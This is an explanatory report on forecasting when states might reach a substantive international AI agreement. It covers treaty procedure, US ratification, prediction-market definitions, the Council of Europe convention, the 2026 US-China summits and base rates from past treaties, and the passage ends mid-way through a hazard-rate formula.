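# Forecasts of when a substantive international AI agreement could arrive

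## How treaties are made and how their timing is forecast

An international AI agreement is a commitment between states about how they, or the companies on their territory, develop and use AI. Proposals range from shared safety standards to a halt on building more capable models. Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Forecasters have tried to estimate when, if ever, states will reach a substantive agreement, meaning one that requires states or AI developers to make an important change in their behavior that they would not otherwise make.

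As of early December 2026, no treaty limits the development of frontier AI. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The US Treasury secretary said their presidents agreed in November that humans should take part in any major military decision that involves AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, while President Trump used his own speech there to oppose international control of the technology, which he called a "globalist scheme".

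### From proposal to entry into force

An agreement starts as a proposal, which anyone can make and which commits nobody. One example is Guterres's appeal for safeguards within a year, reported in Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). Talks among many states usually also need a negotiating mandate, which is a decision by governments to open negotiations on a stated subject. The mandate is often a resolution of the General Assembly or another international body. Opponents can easily stall a treaty at this stage by arguing over what the talks may cover. Two states that want a deal with each other don't need a mandate, because their leaders can tell officials to begin.

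Negotiators then agree on a text and adopt it. Adoption fixes the wording but creates no duties under the treaty. The remaining steps are mostly paperwork, but they determine when obligations begin. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) describes them in order.

States then sign the treaty. In most treaties among many states, a signature is only a promise to consider consenting later. The signatory takes on no positive duties under the treaty, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. A state consents by ratifying, which it does by depositing a formal document with the treaty's depositary, the office that keeps the original (for several hundred treaties, the UN Secretary-General). A vote in the national parliament does not by itself ratify the treaty internationally. The gap between signing and ratifying gives governments time to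 win approval at home and pass any laws they need, and there is generally no deadline. A state that never signed can usually join by accession, a single step with the same legal effect as ratification.

Even then, the treaty may not have legal effect. It enters into force only when it meets the conditions in its own text, which vary widely. The 1967 protocol on refugees required the consent of six states, and the Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, required sixty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by every state on an attached list, so any one of them can keep it from entering into force. States that have consented become parties once the treaty is in force for them.

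Anyone drafting an AI treaty would face the same choice. A treaty that needs only a few ratifications can enter into force quickly, but perhaps without the United States or China. Requiring both countries to ratify would prevent this, but it would also give each of them a veto.

Some treaties allow provisional application, under which states carry out the terms before the treaty is in force or before they have finished their own approval procedures. Treaties between two states also often use what the handbook calls definitive signature, where signing alone expresses consent to be bound. International law would therefore allow a US-Chinese agreement to take legal force within a day of signature, which is almost never possible for a convention open to all states.

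### Treaties and political declarations

Governments often publish a declaration instead of a treaty. Declarations can look much like treaties, with a ceremony, a long list of countries and solemn language, but the signatories do not intend to create legal obligations. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a guide to human rights terms, notes that drafters often choose the word "declaration" deliberately to signal this lack of intent. However, the guide also points out that provisions of the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights have since become binding as customary law, which grows out of what states consistently do from a sense of legal duty.

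Declarations can carry moral and political weight without being legally binding. *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan, 2023), a legal survey for the US Congress, gives the example of the Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 nations made such commitments on borders, human rights and military confidence-building. A state that breaks a commitment of this kind may damage its reputation but faces no other penalty.

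Declarations are much easier to get than binding agreements. They need no ratification and no threshold, and a summit can produce one in an afternoon. A summit can also end with less. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, described the September meeting of Trump and Xi as ending without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had already announced plans for the incident channel. Forecasts that count any joint statement as an agreement predict a different event from forecasts that count only binding ones, so their numbers should differ a lot.

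### Why American consent is hard to obtain

US companies build many of the most capable AI systems, so an agreement without the United States would leave out much of frontier AI. The US Constitution lets the president make treaties "provided two thirds of the Senators present concur". The U.S. Senate's *Advice and Consent* recounts that an early draft gave this power to the Senate alone.

If all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes to reach two thirds, and 34 senators can block it. No party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so in practice a president needs votes from the other party.

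A treaty can also fail before the final vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the process. The president submits the treaty, and it goes to the Committee on Foreign Relations, which can report it to the full Senate or decline to act. If the committee doesn't act, the treaty stays there from one Congress to the next, with no deadline for a decision. If the committee reports the treaty but the Senate doesn't finish with it before the Congress ends, it goes back to the committee, which has to report it again. On the floor, a simple majority can amend the text or attach reservations, and opponents can prolong the debate.

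Further steps may remain after the Senate votes to approve a treaty. Mulligan explains that amendments to the text take effect only if the other countries accept them, and that the president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting the Senate's conditions. The president ratifies treaties and the Senate gives its advice and consent, although newspapers commonly write that the Senate "ratified" a treaty. The United States ratified the Genocide Convention in 1988, 40 years after the UN adopted it.

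Presidents usually use another route, the executive agreement, which binds the United States under international law without the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Commentators whom Mulligan cites estimate that more than 90% of the country's international agreements take this form. Some rest on an ordinary law passed by both houses of Congress, as the North American Free Trade Agreement did. Others rest on an earlier treaty. Still others rest on the president's own constitutional powers, as did the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. President Obama joined the Paris Agreement on climate change by executive agreement, despite objections that it should have gone to the Senate.

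The law is unsettled on whether a president could take an AI agreement down this route. No court has said which subjects require a treaty, and when opponents challenged the trade agreement on this ground, a federal appeals court held that this was a political question that judges could not answer. State Department rules list eight factors to weigh, including the risks to the nation as a whole, past practice and Congress's preference.

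If an AI agreement resembles arms control, past practice suggests that it would probably go to the Senate as a treaty. Presidents have usually submitted arms control agreements this way, and the Senate has declared that it will consider agreements limiting US armed forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" only under the treaty procedure, which requires a two-thirds vote. A statute generally allows such limits either by treaty or by further legislation. Congress used legislation in 1972 to approve President Nixon's interim agreement with the Soviet Union on strategic weapons, a five-year stopgap while the two sides negotiated a permanent agreement. It is unclear whether a cap on training large AI models would limit "armaments", and this would probably depend on how the agreement describes its purpose.

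In international law, a "treaty" is any binding agreement between states, but in American domestic law the word generally means only the kind that goes through the Senate. If the United States made a binding executive agreement on AI, a forecasting question about whether it will "join a treaty on AI" could resolve yes under the international definition and no under the American one.

### Four kinds of forecast

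Forecasts of an AI agreement come from platforms and markets, from surveys, from written scenarios and from wargames.

Forecasting platforms ask the public a question, such as whether a given set of countries will sign a binding agreement before a given date, and combine the answers into one probability. Prediction markets derive a probability from the price of a contract that pays one dollar if the event happens, so a price of 12 cents suggests that traders put the chance near 12%. Both depend on resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether a question resolves yes or no. These rules often matter more than the question's headline because they determine whether a declaration counts and whether signature is enough.

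The market price of an unlikely, distant event can stay higher than the chance most traders would give it. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if there is an AI treaty within four years trades at 3 cents, and a trader thinks the true chance is close to zero. Betting against the treaty costs 97 cents and earns 3 cents after four years. Unless the exchange pays interest, a savings account earns more, so few people will bother to make the bets that would push the price down.

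Some opinion surveys collect probabilities, but many record whether respondents favour an agreement, or how feasible they find one on a five-point scale. A large majority in favour of a treaty is not evidence that one is coming soon. It also matters who answered, because AI researchers know the technology but may know little about the Senate, while diplomats often know the Senate but little about the technology. Averages can also hide disagreement. If half of a panel gives 5% and the other half 65%, the average is 35%, which nobody on the panel gave.

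A written scenario is a story about how the future could go, usually with dates. It is useful for showing how an agreement could come about, including who moves first, what frightens them into it, and how the two sides check on each other. It is weaker as a prediction than it feels, because every added detail makes the story more vivid but less likely. If an agreement depends on five steps, each with a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about 17%. An author may pick a date because it is the most likely year or because it makes the story work, but neither reason implies that an agreement by then is more likely than not.

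Wargames also produce stories, but the players' decisions determine the ending. Players act as governments and companies and respond to events that the organisers feed them. This can reveal obstacles that a lone author would miss, such as a delegation that wants a deal but cannot find anything to offer. However, the organisers choose the crisis, and the players do not face voters or generals afterwards. If six out of ten groups sign an agreement, that would imply a 60% chance of a real agreement only if the game's opening crisis were certain to happen and its players behaved as real governments do.

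### Reading and scoring a probability

Most numerical forecasts give the probability of an agreement by a certain date. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might give a 20% chance by the end of 2030 and a 40% chance by the end of 2035. These figures are cumulative, so the 40% includes the 20%, and the remaining 20 percentage points are the chance that an agreement first arrives between 2031 and 2035. This forecaster thinks there will probably be no agreement by the end of 2035. The cumulative probability might also level off below 50%, in which case there is no date by which the forecaster expects an agreement.

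Forecasts with different end dates are easier to compare as hazard rates, the chance per year that an event happens given that it has not happened yet. Counting from the end of 2026, a 20% chance over four years is about 5.4% a year. The forecaster gives another 20 percentage points to the next five years. Since there is an 80% chance of no agreement before then, those 20 points amount to a 25% chance over the five years, or about 5.6% a year. The two figures therefore imply an almost constant yearly chance.

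When an ordinary treaty needs ratification, states sign it before it enters into force, so the probability that it is in force by 2030 cannot be higher than the probability that they have signed it by then. It should usually be much lower.

Whether to believe a forecaster depends partly on their record. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen: of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 10% likely, about one in ten occurs. The Brier score puts a number on overall accuracy. For each question, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and square it, then average over the questions. Lower is better, and zero is perfect. Here is a made-up forecaster with four questions:

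| Event | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two governments hold a second round of AI talks | 0.90 | 1 | 0.01 |
| They publish a joint statement | 0.70 | 0 | 0.49 |
| They sign a binding agreement | 0.20 | 0 | 0.04 |
| A third state joins them | 0.10 | 0 | 0.01 |

The squared differences add up to 0.55, and dividing by four gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Most of the sum comes from one confident forecast that was wrong. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Answering 25% every time would have been perfectly calibrated, since exactly one event in four happened, but its score of about 0.19 would still have been worse than that of the forecaster in the table. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones, which a perfectly calibrated forecaster can lack.

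Four questions are far too few to judge a forecaster, and the problem is worse for treaties because most questions about them resolve to no. Someone who gives every proposed treaty a 2% chance will get a near-perfect score of 0.0004 on each question for years, until a treaty arrives and they score 0.96 on that one. Until then, nobody can tell from the record whether they understood something about diplomacy or were just betting on nothing happening.

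## Which agreements would count

Scoring a forecast of an AI agreement requires deciding what counts as one. Someone who predicted in January 2026 that the United States and China would "reach an agreement on AI" this year could reasonably claim to have been right, citing the two countries' dialogue and incident channel. But the more detailed questions on forecasting sites resolve to "no" on the same events.

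### How definitions differ

The most familiar difference between agreements is legal force, which determines whether declarations count, but it is a poor guide to importance. A binding treaty might require only an annual meeting. Two governments could informally agree to each cap AI training under their own laws, which would matter a great deal without creating any international obligation.

Definitions also differ on who has to take part. Some set a minimum number of states, and small states count toward it. Andorra, Iceland and San Marino have all signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, though none has a frontier AI company. A question that requires the United States and China to take part is much harder to satisfy, but it is closer to what most people want to know.

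An agreement could cover the development of frontier AI or a narrower use, such as AI in courts, policing or weapons. A treaty on autonomous weapons, which governments have discussed for years, would be an AI treaty, but it would not regulate the training of new models. Agreements on frontier AI could also differ in how much they require of states, from exchanging views to reporting large training runs, testing models before release, or stopping training above some threshold.

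Some definitions count only agreements with verification, such as data centre inspections or chip tracking, while others also count unverified promises. Definitions also differ on whether an agreement must be signed, ratified or in force. States began signing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, so a forecasting question about signature would have resolved yes that year, but one about entry into force would still be open 30 years later.

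### Four definitions in use

The loosest of four wordings that forecasters have used comes from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. Its page *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* includes an entry for an international treaty or agreement "centered on AI". The page's creator told a trader that the agreement must be legally binding and signed by at least three countries. The Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which governments issued at AI summits in 2023 and 2024, do not count, but agreements like the Montreal Protocol on ozone and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would.

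This rule sets no minimum for what the agreement must require, and it doesn't mention verification. It also doesn't make clear whether signing a binding type of agreement is enough, or whether the agreement must already be in force. If 30 states signed an AI treaty on December 20, under the usual procedure it would not yet bind any of them. The creator promises to use their best judgement in ambiguous cases, so traders are partly betting on how one person will read the rule.

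The same page has a separate entry for a pause in AI capabilities of at least a month. That entry requires an agreement among frontier companies but no government involvement, so it could resolve yes even if the treaty entry resolved no.

The forecasting platform Metaculus has a question about a treaty that controls or monitors AI development, with the United States and China as parties. The requirement that both countries be parties is demanding, because signing a treaty usually isn't enough to make a country a party in the legal sense. The monitoring requirement is much easier to meet. A treaty that required both countries to report their largest training runs to each other would meet it, even if nobody ever had to cancel a run.

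Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, which runs until the end of 2033, has the strictest wording. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Governments would have to stop training of frontier systems above a defined threshold, or strictly limit computing power or capability with the clear aim of preventing AGI. The restriction must be binding or enforced, and it needs a real enforcement mechanism, such as chip controls, inspections, penalties or plans to shut down illegal training runs.

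A moratorium can meet the question's participation test in two ways. In the global option, all major technological powers adopt it, including at least the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom. In the coercive option, only some of them adopt it, but they commit to stopping everyone else. They must apply pressure, such as sanctions or export controls, and make credible statements about going further, which might include cyber or military action. An American and European coalition that threatened to disable Chinese data centres could therefore result in a yes, even though most people would hesitate to call this an international agreement.

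Neither option requires a treaty. The criteria also accept "a coordinated set of national policies", so a moratorium could count without a US Senate vote. In this respect the moratorium question is easier to satisfy than the Metaculus one, although its substantive requirements are much stricter.

The last wording concerns the official talks between Washington and Beijing, which diplomats call Track 1 to distinguish them from meetings of academics and retired officials. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* covers the period to the end of 2027. The two governments would have to publish a joint document committing them to a shared technical benchmark or evaluation framework for AI safety. The document would have to name the framework, or at least specify the thresholds or methods they will use to build one. Recognising each other's national standards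 would not count.

The document does not need to be binding, but officials of cabinet rank or their direct deputies must sign or formally endorse it. The US examples are the secretary of state, the secretary of commerce and the national security adviser. They do not include the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has handled much of the AI diplomacy with China, but he is of cabinet rank and the list seems to be illustrative.

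Separate, nearly identical statements from the two governments also count as one joint statement if they are released within 24 hours of each other and both refer to an agreement reached in the official talks.

These four definitions are not stricter and looser versions of the same test. A joint US-Chinese benchmark would satisfy only the last one. A treaty between the two countries would be enough for Metaculus but would not meet the three-signatory requirement. One event must be at least as probable as another only if the second cannot happen without the first, so forecasters who give a moratorium a higher probability than a treaty are not necessarily contradicting themselves, even before allowing for the different deadlines.

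### The Council of Europe convention

One binding treaty about AI already exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, adopted the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Israel and several smaller European states signed on the first day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in 2025, but China has not signed.

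The convention requires parties to make sure that AI systems are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their lifecycle. It sets out general principles, such as transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. It also requires remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and procedures for assessing and reducing risks. Each party must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but decides for itself whether to impose one.

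The convention's exemptions exclude most of what a treaty on frontier AI would address. Parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, and it does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A company that trains a very capable model without making it available for use would therefore mostly fall outside the convention.

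Parties can also choose whether to apply the convention's obligations directly to private companies or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This flexibility made the text easier for countries with different legal systems to accept. It also means that ratification might change little in a country that already has laws on privacy and discrimination.

The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. A year after it opened for signature, none had. The threshold is low, and a few small states could provide most of the ratifications, so anyone trading on a question about entry into force would do well to check the current count, which the Council of Europe publishes. Once the convention is in force, the parties will report to a conference on what they have done, but it provides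 for no inspections.

It is unclear whether the convention would count for Manifold's three-country question. It is a binding kind of agreement centred on AI, and more than three countries have signed it, but they signed before 2026 and the page covers events in 2026. If the fifth ratification brought it into force this year, a trader could argue that it had just become legally binding, and the question's creator would have to decide. Either way, the treaty would do almost nothing to limit frontier AI.

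### The 2026 summits between Trump and Xi

The agreements between the United States and China are the opposite case, because they involve the countries that matter most but create few duties, if any. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, first during Trump's state visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15. Fudan University (2026) credited that visit with helping to bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists from Stanford's DigiChina, was more reserved and discussed the "uncertain promise" of the new consultation channels.

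Officials had done much of the work on AI before the second summit, in Washington in September. The two countries' teams discussed AI during their trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. Trump kept expectations low, saying on September 24 that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", which he said was also China's position (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

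Each government then published its own account of the results, dated September 26. The American text is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese text is *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. They are almost the same on AI. The American text announces a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). The Chinese text has the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI". Both promise a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

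The main difference between the American and Chinese accounts is what they call the technology. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese list doesn't mention this agreement and uses "AI" throughout. The accounts also differ slightly on timing, with the next exchange due "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one. The AI item is seventh on the Chinese list.

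Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, no one had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). So it's hard to tell what would count as breaking the agreement. If an American model attacked a Chinese bank and Washington stayed silent, Chinese officials could complain, but they could not point to a sentence that required a warning.

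Michael Kratsios, the US president's science and technology adviser, wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported.

Bessent described more ambitious plans on November 10, before the third summit. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That exchange would not satisfy the benchmark question, which requires a commitment to one shared framework.

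Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump told NBC afterwards that they both thought at least "minimum guardrails" would be good, but that they had not gone into what these would be (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). On the same day, he spoke against global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

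Bessent's description of the understanding on military AI changed during his remarks to CNBC, which AsiaOne carried. He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then said it should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should be launched without a human. The first commitment would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the last might be satisfied if a general approved a campaign and left everything after that to software.

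The Chinese accounts do not settle which version is right. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". That is close to what Bessent described, but it appears as Xi's own view of what the countries should do. The readout lists one point of agreement, an action plan for "strategic stability". The longer Chinese-language readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), adds that Trump suggested closer cooperation on farm goods, energy and superintelligence. Neither readout mentions guardrails or military decisions.

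The September results are better documented than the November ones, because both governments published the same commitments in September in nearly the same words, while the agreement American officials described in November does not appear in the Chinese readouts. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, so a written version could still follow.

### How the definitions classify each case

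The last row of the table is a hypothetical treaty, in force between the United States and China, that caps the size of training runs and allows inspections. The deadline affects a verdict only where the table mentions it.

| Case | Binding AI agreement among three or more states, in 2026 | Treaty on AI development with the US and China as parties | Enforced moratorium on frontier AI | US-China commitment to a shared benchmark |
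|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Right kind of agreement, but states first signed it in 2024 | No: China has not signed | No: it halts nothing | No |
| Washington summit, September 2026 | No: two states, no binding text | No: not a treaty | No | No: near-identical statements, but no benchmark |
| Shenzhen summit, November 2026 | No: two states, no binding text | No: not a treaty | No | No: no matching statements and no benchmark |
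| Imaginary US-China treaty capping training runs | No: only two states | Yes | Only if the EU and UK join, or if the two commit to coercing others | Only if it includes a shared framework for evaluating models |

Calling the September 2026 agreement non-binding is an interpretation, but a fairly safe one. The two governments published a fact sheet and a list of "deliverables and understandings", which is not how states normally record legal obligations. However, a document's title does not decide whether it is binding under international law, and governments have used binding agreements to set up communication channels. The United States and the Soviet Union created their hotline in 1963 with a signed memorandum that took effect the same day.

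The imaginary treaty would probably be the most important AI agreement ever made, yet it clearly satisfies only one definition. It fails the loosest one because the question's creator wanted to exclude minor deals between two countries and chose a rule that excludes this treaty too. It could also fail the moratorium question because Britain did not join, even though Britain trains few of the largest models. Neither question is therefore a reliable guide to when the two leading AI powers will restrain themselves.

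### Whether weak agreements should count

The case for counting weak agreements is that strong ones often grow out of them. In 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which mostly committed them to doing research and sharing information. Two years later, the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals. A forecaster who counted only binding cuts would have missed the 1985 framework that made them possible. Analysts made a similar point about the Washington summit in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit produced no major breakthrough, but they thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

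Forecasting weak agreements is also useful practice. A question about whether a dialogue will meet again resolves within months, so forecasters can learn from the result much sooner than they could from a question about a moratorium by 2033.

Leaders can produce weak agreements whenever they like. If "minimum guardrails" counted, a president could meet the definition by giving an interview, and the forecast would be predicting what presidents say in interviews. Many frameworks also don't lead to stronger commitments the way the ozone convention did. Governments agreed on a climate convention in 1992 and on binding targets for rich countries in 1997, but the United States never ratified the targets.

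A strict definition seems better for the main forecast. If a weak agreement later grows into one that meets the strict definition, the question will resolve yes then, so strictness only delays the resolution. A loose question that resolves yes on a statement alone stays resolved, even if nobody acts on the statement. The incident channel can still raise a forecaster's estimate of a later treaty without itself counting as a treaty.

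An unverified treaty should count as a substantive agreement if it requires something important, because whether states have agreed is a separate question from whether they comply. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, for example, is a binding ban on a whole class of weapons, but it has no inspection system. The Soviet Union broke it by running a huge secret weapons programme while it was a party, yet it would be odd to claim that no agreement existed.

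However, it should not count as evidence that anyone has slowed down. In the 1970s each superpower could count the other's missile silos from satellites, so some arms control worked without inspectors on the ground. Satellites can also find large data centres, but they cannot show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A forecast about an AI treaty is therefore much weaker evidence of actual restraint unless its resolution criteria require some form of checking, as the moratorium question's do.

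### What a limit on frontier AI would have to specify

An agreement to limit frontier AI would need an objective, because the objective determines what the limit must cover. Bessent said the current dialogue aims to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. Governments could pursue both aims without limiting any models.

An agreement to stop anyone from building a system that humans cannot control would have to limit training and internal company use, because such a system could do harm before its release. If the aim is to keep tools for cyberattacks away from criminals, controlling access to models and protecting them from theft would matter more, and training could continue. A pause to give safety researchers time to catch up would need a plan for their research, or the same problem would remain when the pause ended.

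The United States and China would also have to agree on how the limit would affect their relative positions. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. China has a reason to refuse a freeze at current levels, which would preserve that lead, while the United States has a reason to refuse an equal cap set high enough for Chinese companies to catch up.

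An agreement has to limit something inspectors can measure, and the usual candidate is the computation used to train a model. A fixed cap on computation gets weaker as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to reach a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, then after three years a model trained just under the cap would be as capable as one that originally needed 27 times as much computation. The parties would need a procedure for lowering the cap, or the treaty could remain in force long after it stopped constraining developers.

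The parties would also have to agree on how the limit ends. A fixed term is the simplest option and probably the easiest to sign. But everyone would know the end date in advance, so each side could build data centres during the term and start enormous training runs the day after it expires.

Alternatively, the limit could end when certain conditions are met. The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter from October 2025, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. A treaty would have to specify who decides which scientists count and how much agreement makes a consensus. If the United States and China must both agree to lift the limit, either can make a temporary pause permanent, but if one can lift it alone, the limit lasts only until one of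 them wants it to end.

States will also want the right to leave the agreement in an emergency. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, and North Korea announced its withdrawal under this clause in 2003. Three months may be too short for AI. A country that already had chips and data centres could prepare a training run during the notice period and begin it on the day it left. A longer notice period, or a rule keeping some chips under joint supervision, would give the other parties more time to respond, but either would make governments more reluctant to join.

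Most forecasting questions don't cover how an agreement ends. Manifold's moratorium question sets no minimum duration, so it would still resolve yes if governments adopted a fully enforced halt and abandoned it six weeks later. A forecaster who cares whether frontier AI is under limits in 2034 would need a question about which limits are in force that year.

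## How long treaties take, and the starting estimate this gives

You can make a rough forecast of when an AI treaty could arrive from how long other treaties have taken, even if you know nothing about AI politics. This approach uses a base rate, meaning how often or how fast similar things have happened before. It is a reasonable starting point for the strict kind of agreement, a binding one that limits frontier AI development and includes the United States and China.

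### Eight negotiations

| Treaty | First serious proposal | Talks on a text begin | Opens for signature | Enters into force | Years from start of talks to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Oct 1958 | Aug 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 2.9 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1972 | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | 12.8 |
| START (US-Soviet nuclear arms cuts) | May 1982 | Jun 1982 | Jul 1991 | Dec 1994 | 9.1 |
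| Montreal Protocol (ozone) | Apr 1983 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 0.8 |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | Oct 1996 | Feb 1997 | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 | 0.8 |
| High seas treaty | Jun 2004 | Sep 2018 | Sep 2023 | Jan 2026 | 5.0 |
| WHO pandemic agreement | Nov 2020 | Feb 2022 | Not yet | Not yet | 4.8 so far |
| Plastics treaty | Sep 2021 | Nov 2022 | No agreed text | Not yet | 4.0 so far |

The dates of signature and entry into force are a matter of record, but deciding when a proposal became serious and when talks began takes some judgement. For the high seas treaty, the United Nations dates the first discussions to 2004. A working group held nine sessions between 2006 and 2015 before the General Assembly decided to develop a treaty. A preparatory committee met in 2016 and 2017, and counting its first meeting as the start of talks gives seven and a half years instead of five.

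For the six finished treaties, the median time from the start of talks to signature is about four years. The median from signature to entry into force is two years, and the median for the whole process, from first serious proposal to entry into force, is 12 years.

The two quickest treaties had advantages that an AI treaty might lack. The Montreal Protocol built on the ozone convention of 1985, and only a few companies made the chemicals it restricted. The landmine negotiators moved fast partly because they went ahead without the countries most likely to object. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A group of willing states could probably write an AI treaty just as quickly, but that treaty would leave out most of frontier AI.

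The pandemic agreement stalled after governments adopted it. They created a negotiating body in December 2021, and it finalised a text in April 2025 after 13 formal rounds, according to IISD's *WHO member States adopt pandemic agreement*. The World Health Assembly adopted the text that May, but countries got the votes only by postponing the most contentious details, according to NPR's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo'* (2026). These details concern an annex on how countries share samples of new pathogens and the vaccines companies develop from them.

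Nobody has signed the agreement, despite NPR's headline. According to the World Health Organization (WHO), it opens for signature only after the assembly adopts the annex, and enters into force 30 days after 60 countries ratify it. The annex was due at the 2026 assembly. Governments now aim to finish it by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

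The plastics negotiators do not have a text. They began in 2022 with a two-year timeline, according to CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026). IDDRI's *What international environmental negotiations reveal about the state of the world* warned that this looked too short, because preparatory discussions about the high seas had taken more than ten years. The talks adjourned in Busan in December 2024 (PINA's *Plastic pollution treaty negotiations adjourn in Busan, to resume next year*) and collapsed in Geneva in August 2025 (SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026)).

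About 100 countries want the plastics treaty to address the growth of plastic production, while the United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit on it, according to KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*. The next round of talks is in Nairobi in March 2027. AI negotiators could face a similar dispute, because some states would want to limit the training of new models and others would want to limit only their use.

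### From signature to legal force

Larger samples give a better idea of how long the last stage takes, although they mostly count from adoption, which can come some months before signature. KEI's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists about 50 treaties, most of them on intellectual property. For the 19 treaties on other subjects with a stated duration, the mean time from adoption to entry into force is 2.9 years and the median is 1.8. These figures correct the list's date for the landmine treaty, which entered into force in 1999, not 2009. Without the correction, the mean is 3.4 years and the median is 1.9.

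In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) got a longer figure using a different measure, the time each of 61 environmental treaties took to enter into force for each European country that had accepted it. The average was 4.2 years. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years, compared with 5.2 for those on river and marine pollution. An earlier study of 33 agreements, which Korula cites, found 5.8 years.

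A treaty can enter into force as soon as the quickest states have ratified it, but Korula's averages include the slow ones. Her averages would be the more relevant measure if an AI treaty needed ratification by both the United States and China, because quick ratifications by other states could not replace theirs.

The high seas treaty needed any 60 states to join before it could take effect. It reached that number two years after opening for signature and entered into force 120 days later (High Seas Alliance's *High Seas Treaty Ratification Tracker*). Germany, Canada and Australia joined only in September 2026, in the week that the treaty reached 100 parties (High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026)). France and China, which had nuclear weapons and had declined to take part in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, joined it more than 20 years after it entered into force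 (Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*).

### A constant hazard rate

The simplest way to turn durations into a forecast is to assume that the hazard rate, the yearly chance of an event that has not happened yet, never changes. If this rate is λ, the probability that the event has happened by time t is:

P(T ≤ t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

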